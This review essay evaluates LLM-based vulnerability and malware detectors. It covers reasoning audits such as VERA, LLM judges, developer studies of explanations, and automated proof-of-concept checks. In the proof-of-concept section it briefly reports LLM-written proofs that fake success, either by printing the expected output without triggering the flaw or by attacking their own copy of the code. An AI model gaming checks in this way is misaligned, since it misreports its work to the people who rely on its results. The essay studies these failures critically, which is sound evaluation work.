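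They compare VERA with an LLM that performs all eight checks on the same records. These are the results for 711 altered records about use-after-free flaws, with recall first and the false-alarm rate second:

| Check | VERA | GPT-4.1 alone | Mistral Large alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 0.53 / 0.00 | 0.62 / 0.13 | 0.98 / 0.01 |
| Assumptions | 0.33 / 0.06 (with GPT-4.1) | 0.34 / 0.05 | 0.96 / 0.09 |
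| Paths | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.68 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.10 |
| Dead code | 0.91 / 0.00 | 0.35 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.22 |
| Coverage | 0.59 / 0.00 | 0.16 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| State changes | 1.00 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.09 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| Aliases | 0.17 / 0.03 (with GPT-4.1) | 0.17 / 0.06 | 0.50 / 0.03 |
| Verdict | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.19 |

VERA clearly beats GPT-4.1 on most of the checks that a program performs. Hu and colleagues conclude that it matches or outperforms the LLM judge on all of them, but their table contradicts this. Mistral Large caught far more scope and coverage errors than VERA for all five weakness types tested, with almost no false alarms. Hu and colleagues also write that VERA's coverage check caught 91.5% of planted errors, but the table gives 59% to 71%, depending on the weakness type. The table is the safer source because it breaks the results down.

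The test favours VERA in two ways. First, Hu and colleagues preferred to plant errors in records with the outcome "no error", which is one of VERA's own labels. Second, a program returns the same result every time, so a check that passed the original record will rarely raise a false alarm on the altered one.

The planted errors also resemble what the checks look for. To defend their choice of errors, Hu and colleagues had three LLMs list every flaw they saw in 3,000 unaltered records, and almost all of the flaws fitted the eight categories. But about 91% of the path errors on those lists were vague descriptions of when a path runs. As the researchers describe it, the path check only confirms that the trace refers to declared paths, so its perfect recall may be weak evidence that it catches the path errors models usually make.

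### What judges do with intact reasoning

A planted-error test also needs unaltered examples, because a judge that flags everything will catch every planted error. *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested three LLM judges on 450 mathematics solutions whose steps had all been approved by people. An LLM replaced one step with a plausible but illogical version. The judges either assessed only that step, given the steps before it, or searched the whole solution for the error.

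| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step: caught the bad step | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Single step: flagged a good step | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole solution: reported an error | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole solution: named the right step | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Whole solution: flagged an intact solution | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 has the best detection rate on single steps only because it also rejects many good steps. Every judge flagged at least two in five of the whole solutions that had no errors. If o4-mini audited 1,000 explanations at its whole-solution rates and 200 contained an error, it would flag 188 of the 200 and 323 of the 800 sound ones, so 63% of its flags would be false.

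Judges also penalized missing steps too little. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps, the judges still rated completeness at about 3 out of 4 on average, compared with a reference score of 2.2. GPT-4.1 assigned the reference scores with access to the deleted steps, so the exact gap is uncertain. A structured record does not reliably solve this problem. In VERA's use-after-free records, Mistral Large caught every planted coverage error, but GPT-4.1 caught only 16%.

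### Do correct verdicts come with better reasoning?

Hu and colleagues then ran VERA on about 9,300 unaltered records from six models, including Sonnet 5 and several smaller open models. The functions are in C and C++ and cover five types of memory and resource flaw. The researchers left out the two checks that depend mainly on an LLM. These are the shares of records that failed each of the others:

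| Check | Correct verdict | Incorrect verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 51% | 48% |
| Paths | 23% | 22% |
| Dead code | 0% | 0% |
| Coverage | 31% | 31% |
| State changes | 39% | 39% |
| Verdict | 64% | 59% |

The rates differ by at most five percentage points, and where they differ, the correct verdicts come with more errors. On this evidence, accuracy and F1 don't predict whether a record will pass.

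Outside security, Shen and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning much more often behind wrong answers than right ones. Luck may explain some of the difference. Half of the functions in the manual audit were vulnerable, and Sonnet 5 classified 59% of all the functions correctly. If it solved some and guessed the rest, it solved about 18% and guessed another 41% correctly. Around 70% of its correct verdicts would then be lucky guesses, reasoned no better than its wrong ones.

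The other possibility is that many of VERA's flags have little to do with the flaw. The scope check fails a record that leaves out any relevant pointer or memory operation, even one that does not affect the verdict. The verdict check's failure rate of about 60% is harder to explain. When the three LLMs listed the flaws in a sample of such records, two of them reported this kind of contradiction in at most 5% and 14%, though the third may have reported it in as many as 74%.

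Some of the contradictions are real. In one record, Sonnet 5 wrote a trace in which a pointer is set to null and used in the next step, then declared the function free of null-pointer errors. But Hu and colleagues do not report how many of VERA's flags on unaltered records a human expert would confirm.

### The same error before and after the fix

If a model follows the code, a fix should change its reasoning. Hu and colleagues therefore compared the records for both versions of each function. The last column shows the rate expected if failures on the two versions were unrelated, which is the product of the two separate rates.

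| Check | Fails on vulnerable version | Fails on patched version | Fails on both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 49% | 51% | 44% | 25% |
| Paths | 22% | 23% | 13% | 5% |
| Coverage | 31% | 31% | 15% | 10% |
| State changes | 38% | 39% | 23% | 15% |
| Verdict | 61% | 62% | 50% | 38% |

The paper's text gives higher figures for three of these checks: 51.1% for scope, 27.7% for state changes and 56.9% for the verdict. It also says that models flagged both versions in up to 80% of pairs in the manual audit, but the audit's table gives 33% to 58%. Failures repeat more often than chance would predict with either set of figures.

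Hu and colleagues infer that models match patterns in the code instead of reasoning about the flaw. Failing the same check on both versions of the code is weak evidence for that, because the versions are nearly identical. A model that overlooks a pointer in one will probably overlook it in the other, whether or not the pointer matters to the fix. A model can also fail the same check twice by making two different mistakes.

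VERA found an error in 98% of the records for safe functions that all six models wrongly flagged. This is only slightly higher than the rate for all records, which is roughly 92% when calculated from the published agreement figures. VERA can describe what models get wrong, but a developer could not use it to decide which reports to read, because it fails about nine records in ten.

### The 87% that ordinary judges miss

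In the paper, an LLM judge reading free-form explanations misses 87% of the reasoning errors that VERA flags. This figure treats every VERA flag as a real error, so a false alarm by VERA counts as a miss by the judge.

The two auditors also read different texts. VERA checked the structured record, while the judge read a separate free-form answer to the same question. Prose without path labels or lists cannot contain an undeclared path or an incomplete list of pointers. The free-form answer may not have contained the mistake, in which case the judge was right to pass it.

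The 87% figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's table of agreement between the auditors. That table implies a miss rate for whole explanations of at most 66% with GPT-4.1 as the judge, 78% with DeepSeek-V3 and 59% with Mistral Large. The 87% may be based on individual checks instead.

Filling in the form may itself cause errors, because the model has to number paths and keep separate lists in agreement, which prose does not require. Nemotron 3 Nano, a small model, failed to produce a readable record in 25% of attempts. Its readable records had the lowest failure rate on coverage (11%), possibly because short records contain less that can be contradicted. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse record can look sounder than it is.

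The requested output format can affect the verdict itself. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether programs met their requirements, using correct and buggy programs for more than 700 tasks. The models misjudged more programs when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a repair. In the longest prompt, the yes-or-no answer came before both, so the request itself seems to have made the models more likely to report a fault.

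Other evidence suggests that models rarely make false statements about simple program structure. In a preliminary experiment for *Trusting the Tool*, a DeepSeek model traced short Python programs, and none of its 337 claims about structure, such as control flow, was wrong. When the model audited 30 pairs of C and C++ functions, its errors were mostly omissions and poor judgements. This is broadly consistent with VERA's results, because VERA's scope and coverage checks penalize omissions. To find out how many of the flagged errors come from the form, experts would have to check whether each one also appears in the same model's prose.

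### Evidence in malware reports

Malware researchers have measured grounding on a larger scale. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Is "Knowing It's Malicious" Enough?*, had seven models analyse 230 malicious Android apps and 25 harmless ones. Each model reported its evidence as an action, an asset and a target, for example "steal, call logs, attacker's server", and cited the functions that supported it. Three scores apply to this evidence:

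- *Syntax authenticity* is whether the cited functions exist in the input, which a program can check.
- *Evidence authenticity* is whether those functions support the claim, as judged by three LLMs.
- *Evidence F1* is how well the evidence matches a report by a human malware analyst.

| Model | Syntax authenticity | Evidence authenticity | Evidence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.9% | 92.1% | 24.2% |
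| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.5% | 87.5% | 26.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3% | 86.6% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 86.6% | 82.7% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 92.6% | 77.5% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.7% | 69.4% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1% | 58.3% | 6.9% |

Qwen2.5 Coder had the best score for citing functions that exist, but its citations supported its claims less often than those of four other models. Checking that a cited function exists is therefore a weak test of whether it supports the claim.

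The gap between the last two columns is much larger. Most of the evidence was grounded, but little of it was what analysts considered important. Part of the gap comes from the references, because 62 reports had to cover all 230 malicious apps and usually described a whole malware family. The matching rule is also less exact than it looks, because the target never affects the result. An item needs 0.8 points to match, and the action (0.6) and asset (0.3), which are both required, already give 0.9 without the 0.1 for the target.

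A model can cite evidence that exists in the code and still reach the wrong verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest evidence authenticity but cleared only 48% of the harmless apps. In one harmless app, a model found WorkManager, Android's standard tool for scheduling background tasks, in the code and wrongly treated it as a channel for receiving an attacker's commands.

Grounding also depended on how much context the models received. When Zheng and colleagues removed information about which functions call which, Llama's syntax authenticity fell from 69% to 53% and DeepSeek-R1's from 90% to 75%, while Gemini's hardly changed. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier.

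The evidence authenticity scores depend on the LLM judges. The judges' rationales mostly agreed with one another, but Zheng and colleagues compared the judges with people on overall report quality, not on whether a function supports a claim.

### Letting the claims decide the verdict

An evaluator could guarantee that a verdict follows from the claims by computing it from them. Choi (2026), in *MARS*, tested this on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, about half of them malicious. An LLM lists claims about a program and gives each a category and a severity from 1 to 5. A fixed rule then adds up the points:

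score = Σ (category weight × severity multiplier)

Suppose a model makes three claims about a program:

| Claim | Weight × multiplier | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious system calls, severity 4 | 2.2 × 1.25 | 2.75 |
| A network address, severity 3 | 1.0 × 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A trusted signature, severity 3 | −1.5 × 1.00 | −1.50 |
| Total | | 2.25 |

Choi used other programs to set a separate threshold for each model. A total of 2.25 is "suspicious" for Qwen3.5, whose threshold is 1.75, but "benign" for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose threshold is 2.575. Anyone can see which claims produced the verdict and recompute it. Choi reproduced all 9,456 stored verdicts exactly, including those from two models that the provider had since withdrawn.

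The claim rule is transparent, but all six models were more accurate when they gave a verdict directly from the same evidence, by between 3.7 and 20.9 percentage points. The gap was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 94.0% with direct verdicts and 73.1% with the claim rule. On Windows programs, counting both "suspicious" and "malicious" as alarms, Gemini's F1 works out at 0.91 for direct verdicts and 0.68 for the claim rule. Direct verdicts still did better when Choi chose thresholds using the test answers.

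Some of this loss comes from the scoring rule, which only adds points and so cannot capture facts that are harmless separately but suspicious together. The weights were also Choi's own choices, and applying a different scoring policy to the same claims changed about half of the stored labels. The gap still suggests that direct verdicts drew on something the scored claims left out. If so, an explanation built from those claims would only partly account for a direct verdict, even if every claim were true.

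The rule also doesn't ensure that the claims are true. A second LLM pass could mark a claim as unsupported, but in these tests the rule still gave those claims full weight. Choi did not measure how many claims were correct. Repeated runs produced different claims, and for all three models tested, direct verdicts were more consistent than the rule's about whether to raise an alarm.

High accuracy here did not require information about the programs' behaviour. A simple classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 94% on Windows programs and 89% on Linux ones using only the processor type, file size, randomness of the bytes, packing and signature. A model that relied on the same cues could give an accurate verdict and then justify it with claims about behaviour that played no part in the decision.

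### Code outside the excerpt

All of these audits are limited by the code or evidence the model received. In `evict_entry`, an auditor can reject the claim about `cache_remove` because that function's body is available. Without the body, the auditor could not rule out the claim, and VERA would issue a warning about missing context instead of an error. VERA also cannot follow pointers through several functions, recognise most code that never runs, or detect memory operations hidden inside unfamiliar functions.

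Missing context matters most for resource leaks, where a program opens something and never closes it. An auditor can confirm a leak only by following every exit path, including those that continue in other functions. The six models flagged 75% of the functions with real leaks and 73% of the safe ones. With equal numbers of each, that gives an F1 of about 0.61, lower than the 0.67 from always answering "vulnerable". VERA also found more errors in these records, which Hu and colleagues attribute to models inventing operations in code they were not shown.

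An assumption that unseen code is safe may be especially hard for an LLM auditor to question. *Trusting the Tool* tested how false analyser notes affected eleven model configurations. Notes claiming that a missing check existed lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. The models disputed notes claiming that an existing check was missing far more often, and those notes never significantly lowered accuracy.

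Telling models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Checking each note in a separate request, then showing the model which notes had failed, raised accuracy by 12 points for one model on 300 new pairs. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance. An auditor could check a classifier's assumptions the same way, by testing each statement in the explanation, such as "the caller has already checked the length", separately against the caller's code.

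## Whether developers can check the explanation

A developer may not know whether to act on an explanation even when an audit can show that the code supports every claim in it. Checkability depends on what people do with a report, so an evaluator has to give reports to developers and record how often they confirm real flaws, how often they reject false alarms, whether their fixes remove the cause, and how long the work takes.

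### Why a trust rating is not enough

Suppose three groups of developers review the same 40 reports: 20 describe real flaws and 20 are false alarms. Each group sees a different format and rates its trust in the tool from 1 to 5.

| Format | Trust | Real flaws accepted | False alarms accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 3.0 | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 20 points |
| Long, fluent explanation | 4.4 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 10 points |
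| Short explanation with line numbers | 3.6 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 60 points |

The last column measures how well developers tell the two kinds of report apart:

difference = P(accept | real flaw) − P(accept | false alarm)

The difference between the acceptance rates for real flaws and false alarms is 100 points if developers accept every real flaw and reject every false alarm, and 0 if they accept both equally often. Fluent explanations get the highest trust rating and the most confirmed flaws, but only because developers who read them accept most findings, including false alarms. A study that included only real flaws would rank that format first. In a scan with 10 real flaws and 30 false alarms, developers with fluent explanations would accept 9 real flaws and 24 false alarms, while those with short explanations would accept 8 real flaws and 6 false alarms.

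An evaluator should publish both acceptance rates as well as the difference, because a missed flaw may cost far more than an unnecessary repair.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), a small study of security analysts on simulated tasks, recommends aiming for appropriate trust instead of maximum trust. Many evaluations still report only trust ratings. In *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025), 12 professional developers sorted alerts from an ordinary analyser and one that uses an LLM. With the LLM, the average time per alert fell from 42.3 to 29.1 seconds and trust rose from 2.7 to 4.1 out of 5. Those figures don't show whether the developers made better decisions. The LLM-based analyser also filters out many false alarms, so the developers may have worked faster because the alerts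 were better.

A wrong explanation can also make developers dismiss a real flaw. *TitanCA* (2026), which describes a system of LLM agents that has found more than 100 CVEs, argues that a correct alert with a wrong explanation can do more damage than a wrong verdict, because the developer sees that the stated reason is irrelevant and ignores the warning. This supports Lu and colleagues' rule of counting such an alert as a false negative, since the flaw stays in the program as if it had been missed, and the developer has also spent time on the report.

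An evaluator should compare developers' review times only alongside the accuracy of their decisions, because a developer who accepts every report without reading it is very fast. The total should also include time spent on findings that appear in one scan and disappear in the next.

### Short and long explanations of flaws in code

*How vulnerability explanations help software practitioners confirm and fix code vulnerabilities* (Al Debeyan, Hall and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies on code. In it, 99 software practitioners worked through exercises with code labelled as vulnerable. The explanations took four forms: the vulnerable lines, the type of vulnerability, a short text, and a long text. Practitioners were better at confirming and fixing flaws with any of the four than with the label alone. They did best with the short text, although they said they preferred the long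 one.

*Towards robust software vulnerability detection* (Debeyan and Hall, 2025), an earlier account of the 99-person survey, reports that short text was both the most effective and the preferred form of explanation. The result on effectiveness is the same in both accounts, so it is safer to rely on than the stated preference.

The gain in confirmations is weaker evidence than the improvement in fixes. An explanation that made people more willing to accept any report would also lead them to confirm more real flaws, as in the invented example, but a person can't repair a flaw correctly just by agreeing that it exists.

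The practitioners were also willing to accept modest drops in precision and recall in return for richer explanations. How much they would give up depended on where in the development process they used the tool. F1 can't capture this trade-off because it treats detection as finished once the tool raises an alarm. Suppose two tools examine code with 100 real flaws:

| | Tool A, label only | Tool B, with explanations |
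|---|---|---|
| Real flaws reported | 80 | 72 |
| False alarms | 80 | 80 |
| Precision | 50% | 47% |
| Recall | 80% | 72% |
| F1 | 0.615 | 0.571 |
| Real flaws that developers confirm | 48 (60% of 80) | 54 (75% of 72) |
| False alarms that developers accept | 24 (30% of 80) | 16 (20% of 80) |

Tool B has the lower F1, but its users confirm more real flaws and accept fewer false alarms. This result depends entirely on the acceptance rates, which are invented here. A team would have to measure them for its own tool, since people saying they would accept a trade-off doesn't show that it helps.

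### Why explanations did not help with suspicious domains

Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026), in *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, got a very different result. They asked 139 people with knowledge of cybersecurity to block malicious internet domains with an AI system's help, and gave explanations to only some of them. Those who received explanations reported lower trust and performed no better than those who didn't, but they did not find the task more demanding.

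The drop in trust may not be a bad result, since people should trust a system less if its reasons are poor. But participants' performance did not improve, as it should have if the explanations had helped them recognise the system's mistakes.

Much of the contrast with code may come from the task. A developer who reads that line 3 permits a length of 32 can check line 3. A person deciding whether to block a domain may have no comparable check, because the answer depends on how someone will use the domain. An explanation of a flaw in code also saves the developer from searching many lines, while a domain has much less to search.

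The type of explanation probably matters too. Roch and colleagues suggest that showing the AI's decision boundary can introduce ambiguity, and that participants applied their own criteria anyway. Such an explanation describes the classifier, but a developer deciding what to repair mostly needs a description of the program, such as a short text about a vulnerability.

Evidence from fraud detection fits this account. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes an experiment in which fraud analysts judged real online purchases. The researchers tested LIME, SHAP and a third method, all of which estimate how much each input feature contributed to the model's prediction. None improved the analysts' decisions compared with showing them the prediction alone.

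These comparisons change the task, participants and explanations at once, so they can't show which difference matters most. A more direct test would give developers the same vulnerable and safe functions, with either a list of influential tokens or a short description of the flaw.

### What developers did with reports on their own projects

Most experiments use code that the participants have never seen. *Closing the Gap* (2024) instead studied 17 professional developers at Microsoft who ran DeepVulGuard on projects they owned. This tool works inside the code editor and marks vulnerable code, names the type of flaw, explains it and suggests a fix. Developers can also ask it questions in a chat.

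DeepVulGuard had done well on benchmarks of past vulnerabilities. Across 24 projects it produced 170 alerts and 50 suggested fixes, but it was impractical because too many of the alerts were false and too many of the fixes did not apply. It often lacked context that the developers had. For example, if a function's callers already check its input, the developer who wrote those callers can immediately reject an alert about unchecked input, but a newcomer to the project might accept it.

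Developers also found the explanations too wordy, which is consistent with the better results for short text in the study of 99 practitioners. Some explanations contradicted the suggested fix. For `greet`, this would happen if the explanation gave the length check on line 3 as the cause but the patch only replaced `memcpy`. The developer would know that at least one of them was wrong, but not which. A tool could catch some of these contradictions before showing the report by checking whether the patch changes the condition named in the explanation.

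A study like this is realistic, but it doesn't establish which alerts are correct. If an owner dismisses an alert, the flaw may be absent or the owner may have missed it. An exercise with known flaws can distinguish these cases, but its participants work with code they don't know. The two kinds of study therefore work best together. The detector in *Closing the Gap* is also about two years old, and current models produce better alerts, so its false-alarm rate is weak evidence about today's tools.

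### When a false alarm gets a convincing explanation

A tool can be designed to explain every alert as if it were correct. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Johnson, Fomina and colleagues, 2025) presents an editor plugin called SAFE. A static analyser, Semgrep, finds possible flaws in Java code, and GPT-4o explains the cause and consequences of each and how to fix it. The prompt instructs GPT-4o to explain "the vulnerability detected", which presupposes that there is one.

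Four experienced security trainers rated explanations of findings from a public test suite, two findings for each of three vulnerability types. They rated 90% of the explanations good or very good for accuracy. But the researchers noticed that even the explanations for false alarms implied a real vulnerability.

Both results can be true because the study defines accuracy as capturing the original warning and the meaning of the code. An explanation that restates a false warning in clear terms can satisfy the first half of that definition. The trainers also rated every explanation good or better on being "faithful", but the study uses that word for text without invented details, which is closer to code grounding.

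The researchers suggest telling the model to validate each finding before explaining it. That might not have helped much with GPT-4o, which had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.59 in their detection test. If half the test cases were vulnerable, GPT-4o must have flagged about 70% of the safe ones. The same calculation gives about 28% for GPT-5, which had a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.78. Validation by a newer model would therefore probably remove more false alarms.

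The trainers judged whether the explanations would help beginners, but no beginners took part. To learn whether SAFE makes people accept false alarms, an evaluator would have to give beginners a mix of real and false findings and count how many of each they accept. The researchers plan a larger study with the intended users.

### How much of the benefit comes from the suggested fix

Mamede, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Vulnerability Detection Reports*, measured repairs directly. Their tool, SECGen, takes findings from the static analyser CodeQL and uses GPT-4o to rewrite them as reports with fixed headings. Each report describes the flaw, its location, why it matters and how an attacker might use it. It also traces the data through the program, suggests a patch and lists the tools used to produce it.

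Twenty-five participants, mostly graduate students, each repaired three C programs of about 100 lines, using a report from a different tool (SECGen, CodeQL or Amazon Q) for each program. Every program had the same kind of flaw, in which it used a pointer to memory it had already released.

| Compared with SECGen | Questions about the flaw answered correctly | Correct repairs | Time for a correct repair |
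|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | No clear difference | Probably fewer | 105 seconds longer |
| Amazon Q | About half as many | None | Not measurable |

The comparison with Amazon Q mostly reflects how well the tools detect flaws rather than how well they explain them. Amazon Q's reports misidentified the flaw in two of the three programs, and none of its suggested fixes was correct, so better writing could hardly have helped.

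CodeQL is the more useful comparison because SECGen starts from CodeQL's findings. Participants understood the flaw about equally well with both, although CodeQL's output was little more than a one-line warning and a rule description. They did better with SECGen only when repairing the flaw, and only SECGen gave them a patch. Mamede and colleagues also think the missing patch explains the extra time participants took with CodeQL. The study therefore shows that a mostly correct patch helps people fix code, but gives little evidence that the written explanation helped. Testing SECGen without the patch would show whether the explanation helps on its own.

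The main result, that people needed only 67% as much time with SECGen as with CodeQL, is also weakly supported. It comes from a statistical model that, for the first program, estimates 211 seconds with SECGen (standard error 275 seconds) and 316 seconds with CodeQL. For the second program, it predicts about 0 seconds with CodeQL and minus 105 seconds with SECGen. SECGen's users may well have been faster, but the model can't support a precise percentage.

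The paper's text and table also give different results for repair quality. The text links CodeQL to more "plausible" patches, which remove the flaw but change how the program behaves. In the table, CodeQL users wrote more patches that failed to remove the flaw. Their odds of writing an incorrect patch rather than a correct one were about five times those of SECGen users, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true difference could be close to zero.

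Participants also said which parts of a report helped them to understand the flaw. Converting the published percentages back into people gives these totals:

| Part of the report | Participants who found it helpful (of 25) |
|---|---|
| Location in the code | 24 |
| Explanation in ordinary language | 24 |
| Suggested patch | 24 |
| Path of the data through the program | 20 |
| Severity | 18 |
| CWE number | 7 |

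All seven people with intermediate experience valued the data path, but only two of the four experts did. Four experts are too few to draw conclusions from. These are also opinions, and the study of 99 practitioners suggests that the form of explanation people like best may not be the one that helps them most.

### What makes a report checkable

A developer needs claims that could turn out to be wrong in a specific place. For `greet`, line 3 rejects lengths above 32, line 5 copies the bytes into a 32-byte buffer, and line 6 writes a zero after them. A checkable report might contain these parts:

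| Part | Report on `greet` | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Cited lines | Line 6 writes past the end of `name` | Line 2 declares a larger buffer |
| Path from input to flaw | `len` passes the check on line 3 and becomes the index on line 6 | Something changes or rejects `len` on the way |
| Triggering condition | `len` is exactly 32 | Line 3 returns early for 32 |
| Assumption | Some caller can pass 32 | Every caller limits the length to 31 |
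| Fix | Change `>` to `>=` on line 3 | The write still happens after the change |
| Proof of concept | Call `greet` with a 32-byte name | The program runs without a memory error |

A report should state the assumption on its own line, because hiding it inside a sentence about attackers makes the finding look more certain than it is.

Fixed headings don't guarantee useful content. SECGen includes a program that checks whether each section mentions the required kinds of information, but not whether the information is true. In the paper's example, a function that creates a random password returns a pointer to memory that is no longer valid. According to the report's section on attacks, someone could make the affected software call the function repeatedly and "manipulate the memory", but the section doesn't explain how. Developers can easily check the location and the patch in that report. The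 attack is harder to check, and GPT-4o may have written it mainly because the form required one. A report format should therefore let a model answer "unknown".

More detail also takes longer to read, and short text worked best in the larger study. Mamede and colleagues suggest showing a brief summary during code review and offering the full analysis to anyone who wants it. The summary for `greet` could be a single sentence with the line, the condition and the fix. A program or an LLM could check the cited lines before a person reads the explanation.

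### How automated proof-of-concept checks work

A *proof of concept* is an input or program that triggers a reported flaw under test. It replaces part of the developer's reading with an observation. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) describes the steps that a person would otherwise take after a static analyser reports a flaw, and has an LLM agent do them:

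1. Interpret the report and find the suspected operation.
2. Work out which path through the program leads there, including the conditions the input has to satisfy on the way.
3. Write an input that follows this path.
4. Run the program on it and check the result.

The last step needs an *oracle*, a check for whether the flaw occurred. For memory errors, developers usually compile the program with a memory sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program when it reads or writes outside its allotted memory. The sanitizer would stop `greet` at line 6 if the name were 32 bytes long.

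Other flaws do not cause a crash, so the oracle has to check for their effects. *Ulysses* (2026), which tests web applications, checks for effects such as a changed database row. The agent that writes the attack runs on a separate machine from the target and the oracle, which makes success harder to fake. For programs that run on a blockchain, *SmartPoC* (2025) compares the program's visible state before and after the trigger and checks whether the change matches the report. An LLM chooses what to watch, but a simple rule makes the final decision.

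*Antiproof* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of proof. A *proof of vulnerability* shows that a piece of code breaks a safety rule when tested by itself. A *proof of exploitability* shows that an attacker could achieve something against the deployed system. Calling `greet` directly with a length of 32 is a proof of vulnerability. It confirms the bad write, but not the claim that an attacker controls `len`, because the test supplied that value.

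Failing to produce a working proof-of-concept doesn't show that a reported vulnerability is false. In *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (2025), LLMs produced working proofs for 68–72% of the known web vulnerabilities in one set of tests. Newer models probably do better, but a tool that discards every unproven finding will still miss some real vulnerabilities.

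Keeping only the alarms with a successful proof can lower F1 even when it removes nearly all the false alarms. The earlier worked example had 100 vulnerable functions, 80 hits and 40 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.727. Suppose proofs succeed for 70% of the hits and 5% of the false alarms. The tool then keeps 56 hits and 2 false alarms, so precision rises from 67% to 97%, recall falls from 80% to 56%, and F1 drops slightly to 0.709. Developers with little time might still much prefer the filtered list. Showing proven findings first and the others further down would avoid the loss of recall.

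### Why a successful test may not confirm the stated cause

A test can also succeed for the wrong reason. *PoC-Gym* (2026), which studies LLM-written proofs for known flaws, gives several examples. Some proofs print the expected result without triggering anything. Others attack their own copy of the vulnerable logic, so the real program never runs the faulty code. Some use a feature as its developers intended and present the outcome as an attack. In what the study calls "force-try" failures, the model stops reasoning about a particular path and tries many inputs to see whether any works.

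One defence is to run the same proof on the patched program, where the signal should disappear. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) did this for published proofs from LLM-based systems. One proof was supposed to demonstrate a flaw in how OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, handles a malformed message, but it passed a null pointer directly to a function, which also crashes the patched version.

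The signal disappeared on the patched build in only 10 of the 30 cases with a result. It persisted in the other 20, but that count somewhat overstates the problem because some of the "patched" builds came from outdated software packages that never received the fix. In a separate test with harmless inputs, the signal still appeared in 7 of the 16 cases with a clear answer, so the oracle itself was unreliable.

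The patch test can reject a correct proof or accept a wrong one. *PoCo* (2025), which generates proofs for blockchain programs, points out that a correct proof may still work after an incomplete patch. A proof can also stop working after a patch even though it never reached the root cause. For example, if exploiting a flaw requires steps A and B, and the patch blocks step A, a proof that performs only step A will fail on the patched version and appear to be valid.

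Better checks reduce these errors but don't remove them. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that combines facts from the code with an automated proof before it reports anything. Of the 31 candidates the agent reported in the paper's benchmark, 24 were real and 7 were false.

Even a sound proof can confirm a flaw in the program without confirming the explanation. Suppose a classifier flags `greet` and writes that nothing limits the copy on line 5. Its agent tries a 100-byte name, which line 3 rejects, then tries other lengths until 32 causes a memory error. The oracle confirms a real flaw, and the error disappears in the patched version, which rejects a length of 32. Both tests pass even though the stated cause is wrong, since line 3 does limit the copy but not tightly enough.

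An evaluator can test the cause by working out what each explanation predicts for several inputs:

| Length | If the check on line 3 is off by one | If nothing limits the copy on line 5 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | No error | No error | No error |
| 32 | Error on line 6 | The copy still fits | Error on line 6 |
| 100 | No error, because line 3 rejects it | Error on line 5 | No error |

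Tests with lengths 32 and 100 distinguish the two explanations, and the sanitizer's report also shows the line where the error occurs. A developer can also apply the proposed fix and repeat the 32-byte test. If the fix only limits the copy on line 5, the error on line 6 will remain.
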